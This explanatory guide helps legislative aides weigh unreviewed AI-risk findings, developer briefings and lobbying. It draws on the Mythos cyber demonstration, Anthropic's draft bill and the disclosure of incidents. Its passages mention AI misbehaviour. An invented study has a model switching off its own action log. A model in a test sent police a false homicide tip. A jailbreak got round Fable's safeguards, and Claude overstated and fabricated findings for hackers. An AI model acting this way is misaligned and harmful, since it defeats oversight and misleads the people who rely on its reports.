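# How unreviewed AI findings reach legislative staff, and how to judge them

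## What reaches a legislative aide, and in what state

Legislative aides research issues, draft bills and advise on votes for a legislator or a committee. Much of what they learn about the risks of artificial intelligence comes from unreviewed findings, which are results that no independent expert has checked for a journal, a conference or an official body. Companies present these findings in private briefings, and advocacy groups, trade associations and visiting fellows bring them too. Aides also come across them in newsletters, on sponsored trips and in answers from AI chatbots. Many unreviewed findings are correct, but an aide usually has to decide how far to trust one before anyone better qualified has assessed it.

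### Who the aides are

Nobody keeps an official count of the people who work for the US Congress. *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023* (Petersen, 2023), a report for Congress's nonpartisan research agency, the Congressional Research Service (CRS), counted 9,247 names in the House telephone directory. Of these, 6,680 worked for individual members, about 15 to an office, with only eight of the 15 in Washington. Another 1,170 worked for House committees, which do much of the detailed work on bills and have lost 38 percent of their staff since 1977. *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022* (Petersen and Wolanin, 2023) used the same method and counted 6,019 people in the Senate. Committees employed 1,194 of them, including 71 on the committee that covers commerce, science and transportation.

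The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), which draws on a website for congressional aides, gives rounder figures of 12,000 aides and an average age of 27. The 12,000 figure also appears on that website, in HillFaith's *Hill Staff Views*. It is plausible, but the total depends on who is counted. The two CRS reports together give about 13,600 people in members', committee and leadership offices, or about 9,000 without those based in districts and home states.

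The average age of 27 is harder to believe. LegiStorm's *Congress By the Numbers* (2024) gives an average of 32 for House staff, partly estimated from graduation years. In *Congressional Brain Drain*, Furnas and LaPira surveyed nearly 800 congressional staff in 2017 and 2019 and found that about a quarter were 40 or older and another 15 percent were 35 to 39. With those shares, an average of 27 would require the other 60 percent to average under 20. Interns may explain part of the gap. In *When Interns Become Infrastructure*, Awan found from House payment records that nearly one in five people working in a member's office on a given day is a paid intern.

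Legislative staff have little time for any one subject. Furnas and LaPira found that more than 65 percent of staff worked at least 50 hours a week, that the average legislative aide dealt with two to six issue areas every day, and that the average tenure was 3.1 years. Most of those in charge of a policy portfolio had been in Congress for only a year or two. In Goldschmidt's *State of the Congress 2024*, 81 percent of senior aides felt overwhelmed by their jobs and 54 percent were satisfied with the knowledge and skills of staff. These figures are rough, because only 138 of about 2,700 people answered the survey and the percentages leave out neutral answers. An earlier survey by the same foundation, reproduced in Brookings' *Congress has a capacity problem*, found that 62 percent of senior staff were dissatisfied with the time and resources members had to understand legislation. However,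 Goldschmidt found that the share of senior staff who were very satisfied with Congress's own nonpartisan expertise rose by 20 percentage points between 2022 and 2023.

Technical knowledge is even scarcer. Congress closed its own technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. R Street's *Republicans’ cognitive dissonance about Congress* also reports a 39 percent fall in staff at the agencies that support Congress. In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson told a House subcommittee in 2026 that staff at every AI training session she gave on Capitol Hill said they felt behind. She was asking for a million dollars to set up a training office, so she had a reason to stress the gap, but the surveys make it easy to believe.

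British offices are smaller. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for rules on the most advanced AI systems, briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that MPs typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. Members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had two to four, and some members of the House of Lords had none. García Martínez judged 80 to 85 percent of the parliamentarians only somewhat familiar with AI, and their staff slightly more familiar. That estimate is one campaigner's impression of people who agreed to meet, and those who declined may know less or may already have had better advice.

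### What arrives, and who has checked it

The most formal thing an aide is likely to receive is a preprint, a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review or without it. Many AI preprints go to arXiv, a free online repository, where volunteer specialists look at each submission. These moderators "are not referees", according to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*. They check that a paper is scholarly and in the right subject category, and typically get through ten papers a day in about ten minutes. If a paper looks acceptable, they do nothing and it goes up. A paper's presence on arXiv therefore means that somebody qualified spent about a minute on it. The large advantage of preprints over most other unreviewed material is that they normally describe the method in enough detail for a stranger to look for faults. Other researchers sometimes do so in public within days.

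A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, test results and risks, which it publishes when it releases the model. The developer's employees run most of the tests and write the report. Some developers also let outside evaluators test the model before release and publish part of what they find. These outside tests are a real check, but the developer decides how much time the evaluators get and how much of the model they can see.

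Company blog posts get less independent review. Researchers, lawyers and press officers may check a post, but they all work for the company. A post often announces a longer paper or system card, and the qualifications tend to be there.

In a demonstration of an AI model, the presenter has chosen the task and probably rehearsed it. The audience learns that the model can do the task at least once, but not how many attempts failed. There is no outside check unless someone in the room asks to try a different task.

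Incident reports describe something that went wrong with an AI system, in use or in testing. Developers, victims, government institutes and journalists all write them, so the amount of checking varies widely. Outsiders can often confirm that the event happened, but they have more trouble confirming the cause because the logs needed to establish it usually belong to the company concerned.

The last type of material is the resignation statement, in which a departing employee explains what they saw or feared. When parliamentarians suspect that talk of danger is hype, García Martínez brings up the departures from OpenAI's safety teams and adds that some former AI company employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to speak out. Giving up that much money is good evidence that a person is sincere, but much weaker evidence that they are right. A statement about lost trust may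 also contain no finding that anyone could check.

### What peer review does, and how long it takes

In peer review, a journal editor or conference organisers send a paper to several specialists who had no part in the work. The reviewers ask whether the method can support the conclusion, whether a more ordinary explanation would fit the results, and what the authors left out. They then recommend accepting the paper, rejecting it or sending it back for more work. They rarely rerun the experiments, so they miss mistakes in code and data, and some reviewed papers turn out to be wrong. But authors have to answer a few sceptical readers, and the published claim is often narrower than the one they first made.

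Peer review and publication take months. One journal received a paper on harmful behaviour in language models on April 18, 2025, accepted it on November 19 and published it on January 14, 2026, nearly nine months after submission. Machine-learning conferences, where much AI research appears, usually decide faster, in three or four months.

Congress works on a different schedule. In March 2026 President Donald Trump asked it for a federal AI framework that would override state laws. The White House wanted the framework that same year, although lawmakers faced long odds and a schedule tightened by the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Playbook Tests Congress’ Appetite for Bipartisan Action* (2026). If a research team had submitted a relevant paper the day Trump's plan came out, and publication had taken the same nine months, the paper would have appeared in December,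 after the election. Sponsors cannot simply wait for the evidence, because a bill that has not passed when a two-year Congress ends lapses and must be reintroduced. An aide with a committee vote next week therefore has to choose between using the preprint and going without the research.

### Why the ready-made summary wins

In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, Hall and Deardorff (2006) propose that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them do more of what they already wanted to do. Lobbyists give these legislators' offices things they are short of, such as policy research, political intelligence (for instance, who will vote which way) and labour. This would explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them, which would be strange if they were mainly trading campaign money for votes or trying to change minds.

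Their assumptions fit the staffing figures well. These are that legislators have to work at a bill to influence it, that staff time is scarce, and that each legislator cares about several issues, some more than others, while a lobbyist specialises.

The model applies consumer theory to a legislative office, which divides its resources between progress on one issue, say AI, and progress on everything else. An office with 100 hours might give 10 of them to AI. If a lobbyist hands over a finished speech that saves it 10 hours, the office has the equivalent of 110. The model assumes that the office keeps the same proportions as its resources grow, so it now gives AI 11 hours. The lobbyist's help adds one hour of work on AI, and the other nine saved hours go to other issues. The same speech would add four hours on AI in an office that gave the issue 40 of its 100 hours, so lobbyists do best by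 helping their strongest allies.

Hall and Deardorff think a lobbyist's help is more like a matching grant than a simple gift, because the office has to put in work of its own to use it. A lobbyist suggests an amendment, and the aide drops something else to develop it with the lobbyist. If the lobbyist matches each hour the aide spends on AI, that time goes twice as far. The office then does more on AI than it would with a simple gift, and it may do less on other subjects.

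A summary is about the easiest kind of help for an office to use. Hall and Deardorff describe lobbyists condensing research into a "politically user-friendly form", and quote a senator from a 1960 study who could learn from lobbyists "in thirty minutes or less what it would take me hours to learn". Neutral summaries can be slow to arrive. Wilson reported that CRS had a backlog of thousands of bills without summaries. In Goldschmidt's survey, one Senate legislative director said that overloaded staff turn to "compromised assistance from private sector entities with conflicted interests". Hall and Deardorff's theory also explains why small nonprofits with no money for campaigns get meetings, since they have research that the office lacks.

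Under the model, an aide who accepts the summary is behaving sensibly. The group wants what the member wants, its aims are usually public, and a lobbyist caught lying can permanently lose access to the office. These conditions protect the office against lies, but an unreviewed AI finding is more likely to be an honest mistake, or a weaker result than it looks, and the group may fully believe it. The aide also has little reason to read the original paper when the summary already supports the member's position.

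The theory is less reliable when legislators have no settled view, as with much of AI policy. Hall and Deardorff treat persuasion as a less common strategy and predict that lobbyists will seldom approach uncommitted legislators. Yet García Martínez found that cold approaches to parliamentarians worked better than expected, and other studies find groups lobbying undecided legislators as well as allies. An undecided office may well read more carefully than an allied one, since it knows someone is trying to convince it.

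### How a finding changes on the way

By the time a finding reaches an aide, people have usually selected it from many others, shortened it, framed it (chosen the words, the comparisons and what to leave out) and attached it to a policy request. The request, which lobbyists call the ask, is the action the briefer wants from the legislator. One person can do all of this in a single email.

In an invented example, a university team posts a 40-page preprint. The team gave five AI models a simulated office job and watched whether any of them switched off the log that recorded its actions. Each model did the job 100 times under ordinary instructions and 100 times under an order to finish at any cost, for a total of 1,000 runs. No model switched off the log under ordinary instructions. Under the order, one model did so in 12 of its 100 runs and the other four never did.

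An advocacy group that wants the government to license AI developers reads thirty preprints that month and picks this one. From its ten results (five models, two sets of instructions), the group picks the 12 percent result. This selection is the hardest change for an aide to notice, because the other papers and the other nine results are absent. Next, the group reduces 40 pages to one sentence: "A leading AI model disabled its own monitoring in 12 percent of tests." Briefers have a good reason to cut detail. García Martínez advises against dense technical detail because a parliamentarian who cannot repeat an argument will be reluctant to speak on it. But this sentence omits the order to finish at any cost, and the behaviour occurred only under that order. The group then puts the sentence under the heading "AI is already switching off its safeguards", which presents a simulation as a current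 event, and compares the model to a guard who unplugs the cameras. At the foot of the page, it asks the member to co-sponsor the licensing bill.

A trade association that opposes the bill can use the same preprint to report, just as accurately, that "AI models left monitoring in place in 98.8 percent of tests". The remaining 1.2 percent is the 12 runs in 1,000. The association puts its figure under the heading "Safeguards are holding" and asks for a no vote. Both groups' numbers are correct, and an aide with the preprint open could trace them in a few minutes. The preprint has no evidence on whether a licence would have stopped the one model from switching off its log.

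## Judging a frontier developer's briefing

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff know things that outsiders cannot, because they work with models before release and see how customers misuse them. The companies also want things from Congress, and an aide often hears the evidence and the request from the same people in the same meeting. The aide has to judge the two separately.

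### What a government-affairs team does

A developer's government-affairs team follows bills, arranges meetings, writes position papers and sometimes drafts a whole bill. It employs lobbyists, hires outside firms, and brings in a researcher or the chief executive when a subject needs more authority. In Hall and Deardorff's theory, all of this is help that saves a legislative office work, and a finished bill saves it about the most.

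Federal law requires organisations that lobby to report their spending every quarter. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's rose from $560,000 to $1 million (Axios *AI+ Government*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, both records (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's total for that quarter was about twice the $1 million Wilson asked Congress for to set up an AI training office for congressional staff.

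POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter (July to September), 23 percent more than in the second. That puts the second-quarter total at about $6.1 million, of which Nvidia spent about $2.9 million. If Nvidia spent the same in the third quarter, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent roughly $4.6 million. Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), so the AI companies' spending is growing fast, but they are not yet the biggest lobbyists in technology.

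The subjects listed in the filings are more useful to an aide than the totals. In early 2026 Anthropic's lobbyists discussed military procurement and "acceptable use policy", the central issue in the company's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military may use its models. OpenAI's lobbyists discussed copyright, cybersecurity and cloud infrastructure. In the second quarter Anthropic concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and its lobbyists met lawmakers from both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). A company that comes to talk about catastrophic risk may therefore also have a government contract or an export licence at stake.

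The filings also leave a lot out. Lobbyists do not have to name the members or aides they met, or describe what they said. A chief executive who spends less than a fifth of the working week on lobbying does not have to register. The filings do not cover campaign money either, such as the $40 million that Anthropic gave to a super PAC, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026).

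### The warning and the request in one visit

Developers often put a risk and a remedy side by side. On one page of its website, Anthropic warns that powerful models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyber operations, and that humans could lose control of the models. In the next sentence, it offers its own framework as the answer. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likewise presents rapid AI progress as the reason for two policy proposals.

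OpenAI published a blueprint for federal AI law on June 2, 2026, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, adds that the blueprint came out a day after a White House executive order on AI and alongside a draft House bill.

In July Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that Altman would hold more briefings in Washington the following week, for officials and lawmakers, on the company's next family of models and their effects on work. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report, reports that the administration was a few weeks from completing a framework for safety reviews of new models and was considering an independent regulator. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was due in Washington to lobby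 for a similar regulator. OpenAI had just made significant changes to its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request. Altman was therefore going to describe unreleased models to the people who were deciding how to review them.

A briefing given before a model's release is hard to check at the time, because the developer publishes the system card when it releases the model. An aide can write down the two or three most striking claims, with the date, and compare them with the card when it appears.

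At the same event, Lehane argued that a strong new model from the Chinese company Moonshot showed the need for a coherent national standard, partly so that cybersecurity specialists could get American models quickly. The argument is reasonable, but people can cite Chinese competition in support of almost any request. A month earlier, a group of security experts had cited Chinese models as a reason to lift restrictions on Anthropic, and opponents of AI regulation cite them as a reason to have fewer rules.

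In September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, the requirements include common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting, prompt written notice when a model gets round security controls, and pre-release tests that a model must pass to show it is aligned (behaves as its developers intend). Stanciuc remarks that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind, and OpenAI's positions support this. Khan, writing for the Institute for Security + Technology, points out that the outside evaluator in OpenAI's June blueprint cannot block a release. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was also the strongest supporter of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee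 that Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups thought might let the industry police itself.

OpenAI was pursuing the same goal in the states. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism," meaning that if enough states pass matching laws, Congress can later adopt them as the national standard. OpenAI backed a Massachusetts proposal and four California bills. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and computer scientist, said that the company's proposals were vague and that it ultimately wanted to stop states from regulating. OpenAI responded that it had worked with both parties, the administration and statehouses across the country.

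There is nothing wrong with a developer bringing a proposal along with a warning, and most aides would ask for a proposal anyway. But a frightening, well-supported finding can make the proposal seem well supported too.

### The Mythos demonstration and the outside checks

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it thought too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software. On June 9 it launched two successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 had safeguards that the company believed made it suitable for the public. Three days later the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off both models. Anthropic said the government gave the order because it knew of a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic switched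 both models off for every customer.

On June 26, Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, reported that Anthropic had demonstrated Mythos behind closed doors to Rep. Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee. Raw Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026) repeats Garbarino's account that Anthropic told the model to find a weakness in a bank and empty the accounts, and that it did. By his account, the model could also fix the weakness. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," Garbarino said, as quoted in The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026).

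The demonstration shows that Mythos could do this task at least once. The bank was presumably a simulation. The public accounts do not describe how well it was defended, what information the model was given at the start, or how often the model had failed in rehearsal. To someone without security training, breaking into a well-defended bank looks much the same as breaking into a poorly defended one.

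Punchbowl reported that "one unspecified model" had shown a detailed plan for kidnapping a lawmaker in 30 seconds. Raw Story put the kidnapping in its headline and introduced the plan as another use of Anthropic's latest technology, although Punchbowl had not identified the model.

After the demonstration, Garbarino said, "I say act, but I don't know what the answer is." He thought 95 percent of his colleagues did not understand what was going on. He praised the president's executive order on AI and cyber threats and backed a federal framework proposed by Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Watching a model rob a simulated bank is a good reason to worry about bank software, but it doesn't help decide whether a federal law should override state ones, which was a central question about that framework.

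The most useful outside check from the same month is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch separated finding a flaw in software from exploiting it, which means building an attack that uses the flaw. The demonstration had combined the two skills.

Anthropic's claim about exploitation held up. Epoch combined about 15 cybersecurity tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Epoch also explained why some people had seen no difference between the two models. Some early results came from a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview, and some older tests were too easy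 for both models to show a difference.

Epoch was less sure how much Mythos had improved at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had put up to $100 million in free usage into Project Glasswing, so part of the jump may reflect a much bigger search. The startup AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In the heavily audited code of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws mattered.

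Epoch did not run these tests itself, and some of the scores in its index come from Anthropic and OpenAI. The UK government's AI Security Institute did test the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had "substantially exceeded" its already raised estimate of how fast cyber abilities were growing. In one of the institute's simulated networks, Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, and every other model failed all ten.

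Two days after the government's order, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, wrote to the commerce secretary and the national cyber director. SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders experts urge feds not to block Fable access* counted 126 signatures at the time, from security chiefs, company founders and researchers. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. In their view, the jailbreak only let people use Fable to review code for security problems, which GPT-5.5, older Claude models and an open Chinese model could also do.

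The letter was also lobbying to lift the order and put Anthropic's products back on sale, and many of the signatories wanted to use them. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, criticised some signatories for playing down a danger they had earlier emphasised. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, found contradictions in the letter and noted that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. The number and standing of the signatories give the letter some weight, but it was an opinion accompanied by a request, much like the company briefings.

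The letter and Epoch's review largely agree on finding flaws. Epoch's evidence on exploiting them is stronger because it rests on test scores from many models. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose explainer had taken the alarming view, put the chance that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at "50/50" in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thought the question was becoming less important as freely downloadable models caught up. The demonstration gave Garbarino a fair picture of a real ability, but a poor indication of how long only one company would have it.

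### From Anthropic's framework to its draft bill

In June Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, which lists obligations for large developers and also covers preparing society for biological and cyber attacks. The obligations would apply to a company that trains models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. It would have to test for four kinds of catastrophic risk, publish the results, hire an independent evaluator, and report critical safety incidents to the government within 15 days of discovering them. Anthropic also wanted a way to block dangerous models and listed several options.

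It said Congress should preempt state laws, meaning override them with a federal law, only if the federal rules matched or exceeded the strongest measures in the framework, and only on the specific functions that the federal law took over. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported this as the main news of the launch because President Trump was pressing Congress to override state AI rules.

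In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the framework's proposals. The table compares the framework with the draft as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it.

| | June framework | October draft |
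|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A government agency, directly or through the courts | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request; no other agency |
| Grounds for stopping it | Missing reports, an inadequate outside evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
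| Outside evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; shared industry funding is one option | The developer may pay them if the payment does not depend on the results |
| State laws | No preemption without a rigorous federal law, and then only narrowly | Preempts some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

The spokesperson had a point, since court approval was one of the framework's options and the state laws that the draft would override are of the narrow kind the framework described. But where the framework offered a choice, the draft tended to take the option that was lighter for developers. It also dropped a useful ground for action. Under the framework's main option, an agency could act against a company that had skipped its evaluation or hired an unqualified evaluator. Under the draft, the government would first have to show that disaster was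 imminent, and it might be unable to do so because the company had skipped its evaluation.

Much of the public anger was about the figure of 50 deaths, which was not new. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI that Anthropic had supported, uses the same thresholds, and the framework recommended California's definition in a footnote. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the House draft of early June also defined catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. But the House draft uses the figure to determine which dangers a developer has to assess and write about, while Anthropic's draft uses it to determine when the government may stop a model, and also requires the danger to be imminent. An aide who checked only whether the figure had a precedent would have missed this difference.

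The clause that bars other agencies from suspending a model came after the June order, under which Anthropic lost two products almost overnight. Politico described a whirlwind of phone calls between officials and executives beforehand. Baeza Garcia (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that the government lifted the restrictions once the company had added safeguards. The clause would make agencies convince a judge first, so a repeat would be much harder, although lawyers could argue about whether it covers export controls. A company may reasonably want protection from sudden orders, and other developers had also complained about improvised government decisions. An aide should still know that Anthropic wrote this safety bill and that it would also have protected the company from the kind of order it had just received.

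Safety advocates reacted angrily. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Trahan and Obernolte, and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said within days that it would revise the bill. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, reported that a senior Anthropic policy official had walked back parts of the bill, and that officials were growing more distrustful of the company, whose positions seemed to keep changing.

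The retreat came after a leak let critics read the text. An office that receives a confidential draft could ask at the first meeting whether it may show the draft to the committee's lawyers and one informed critic. If the answer is no, the office has only the company's account of what the draft would do.

### What officials heard late

When Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, attended a gathering with President Trump in late September, he did not mention that the company's models had been involved in safety incidents affecting government websites, Curi reports. Anthropic told US officials about the incidents on Thursday, October 8, and published a blog post the next evening. "They were hiding the ball," one official told Curi. On the day of the post, Anthropic also disclosed that one of its models, during a test, had sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. According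 to Bot Mutiny, the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic replied that it had briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and that it was working with the administration's AI task force on a process for reporting incidents. Developers also say the administration's existing process is unclear. Early accounts of an incident are often wrong, so it is fair for a company to want to understand what happened before reporting it. However, Anthropic decided for itself when its reviews were complete, and its chief executive was meeting the president in the meantime.

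Anthropic's own June proposal is a useful standard here. Its 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened, so a company that waited for a long review to finish would miss it. But the deadline covers only "critical safety incidents", which the framework defines as stolen or maliciously altered models, harm from a catastrophic risk, deaths or injuries after loss of control, and certain kinds of deception against the developer. A false tip to the police probably fits none of these. The company could therefore have complied with the rule it recommended to Congress without telling Philadelphia anything. A committee that wants to hear about this kind of incident would need to write a broader definition.

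### Regulatory capture or costly honesty

Critics of these briefings say the companies exaggerate danger for their own ends. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry steers the rules that govern it to its own advantage.

A month later Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few cases. It estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Sen. Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, urged people on social media to wake up and make AI regulation a national priority. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He said they were using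 dubious studies to frighten everyone so that regulation would wipe out open-source models. Meta gave away the weights of its main models at the time, so it also had a stake in the argument.

The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $20 million a year. That is 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer with $5 billion in sales and 10 percent for one with $200 million. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors." But Anthropic's proposed thresholds would exempt the smaller company in this example unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Amodei made a similar argument in response to Sacks in 2025, saying that Anthropic had supported California's exemption for companies with under $500 million in revenue. The thresholds weaken the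 claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but they are less of an answer to LeCun, because a large company that publishes its models' weights would still fall under rules that let the government block a release.

The October draft suggests another kind of capture, in which a company uses the language of safety to get lenient rules. LeCun's accusation is different, since a firm that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for strict ones. Critics sometimes make both accusations at once, so an aide should ask which one a particular clause supports.

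One point in the companies' favor is that they have information outsiders lack. Only Anthropic could see what the hackers were doing inside its accounts, and if it had kept quiet, the senator would have had nothing to react to. Its report also included details that a sales pitch would have left out, such as that Claude often overstated its findings to the hackers and sometimes made things up. But Anthropic did not publish the technical traces that security teams normally use to confirm an attack, and outside researchers complained about that.

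Disclosure has also hurt the companies in some ways. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the general market, although it gained valuable publicity. Months of warnings about the model's powers probably made officials more worried when they heard of the jailbreak. Admitting to the autumn's incidents drew public criticism from officials. According to Curi, even friendly lawmakers were tired of executives who alternated between promising prosperity and warning of doom, and Sen. Bernie Moreno had written to Amodei to complain of "panic-inducing commentary". If the warnings were purely marketing, they annoyed many of the people they were meant to win over.

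Outside testing and the timing of disclosures would help to tell the two explanations apart. If a company is mostly exaggerating, outside tests should support weaker claims than the ones it made. Tests of Mythos did so for its ability to find flaws, but largely confirmed the claims about its ability to exploit them. A company that discloses out of duty should also release bad news when it has no bill to promote, and before a journalist or an agency finds out. Anthropic's October disclosures came from the company itself, but they were late and went out on a Friday evening.

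Aides can also compare what a company tells different audiences. In April Anthropic said that Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability. In June, arguing against the government's order, it said that what the jailbreak exposed was already available in other companies' models. Both statements can be true, because the jailbreak may have exposed only part of what the model could do, but an aide who had heard only one would have had a one-sided picture. A company preparing to sell shares must also describe its risks to investors, under laws that punish misleading statements. If a danger features heavily in the briefing but barely appears in the prospectus, an aide should ask why.

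The best evidence of a company's motive is probably whether the rules it asks for would bind the company itself. Anthropic has supported state laws that apply to it, including New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53. OpenAI opposed SB 53 at first and later pushed to toughen it. These positions are better evidence than a speech about responsibility, and an aide can check each against the text of the bill.

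Knowing a developer's motives for certain would not show whether a finding is sound. Epoch's results would be the same even if every Anthropic lobbyist were cynical, and a sincere company can still run a weak experiment.

### Questions to ask in the room

The company normally chooses the task in a demonstration. An office could ask it to try a task set by someone else, such as the House's own cybersecurity staff, and could give it a day's notice to prepare a safe environment. The company may have a good reason to refuse, such as the risk of damage, but it should be able to state that reason.

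*How many attempts did the model make?* Developers and evaluators often report "pass@1", the success rate on a single try. Others report a figure such as "pass@16", which counts a task as solved if any of 16 tries worked. OpenAI uses pass@16 for its own simulated networks. A model that succeeds one time in ten has an 81 percent chance of at least one success in 16 tries. Either figure should worry an aide if an attacker can retry freely, but the threat is much smaller if the attacker would be caught after the first failure. The aide should ask how many attempts failed, what each attempt cost and how much help the model had at the start.

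*Were the safeguards on, and which version was this?* Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on the same day, and the main difference for the public was the safeguards in Fable. A demonstration with safeguards shows what an ordinary customer can do, while one without them shows what a thief could do with a stolen model or a user could do after a complete jailbreak. People confused two versions of Mythos Preview for weeks, so it helps to record the model's exact name and date.

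*What are you not telling us?* Companies have legitimate secrets, and Anthropic's framework would let developers redact trade secrets and dangerous details from public documents if they note what kind of material they removed. An aide can likewise ask a company in a meeting what kind of information it is withholding. After October, it also makes sense to ask whether the company is reviewing any incident it has not yet reported to the affected agencies. A direct question makes it harder to leave an incident out, and the aide can keep a dated note of the reply.

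*Does the request follow from the evidence?* The aide can ask whether the company would want the same bill if the finding were half as strong. Anthropic had been promoting its framework since June, so no single result from the summer can have prompted it. The aide can then ask which part of the evidence supports each clause of the request. The bank demonstration would support a clause on testing models for cyber abilities before release, but the company would need a different argument for the clause that overrides state reporting laws.

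## Judging the case that industry and investors make against a bill

An office considering an AI bill will also hear from people who want to stop or weaken it. A counter-briefing is a briefing or letter that argues against a bill or disputes the evidence for it. Venture capital firms produce them because they own shares in AI startups. Trade associations, large technology companies and think tanks that favour light regulation also produce them. These groups send letters, one-page summaries and estimates of what a bill would cost, and they urge founders and constituents to write in. Some also pay for staff trips or spend heavily on elections. Their evidence has usually had no more outside review than a developer's demonstration.

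### The campaign against SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 is a good case because its opponents' letters, its author's replies and its successive drafts are all public. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write a safety plan before training, check each model for catastrophic risks before release, hire auditors and be able to shut the model down. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May. The lobbying then became so bitter that Wiener told Fortune (2024) he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is".

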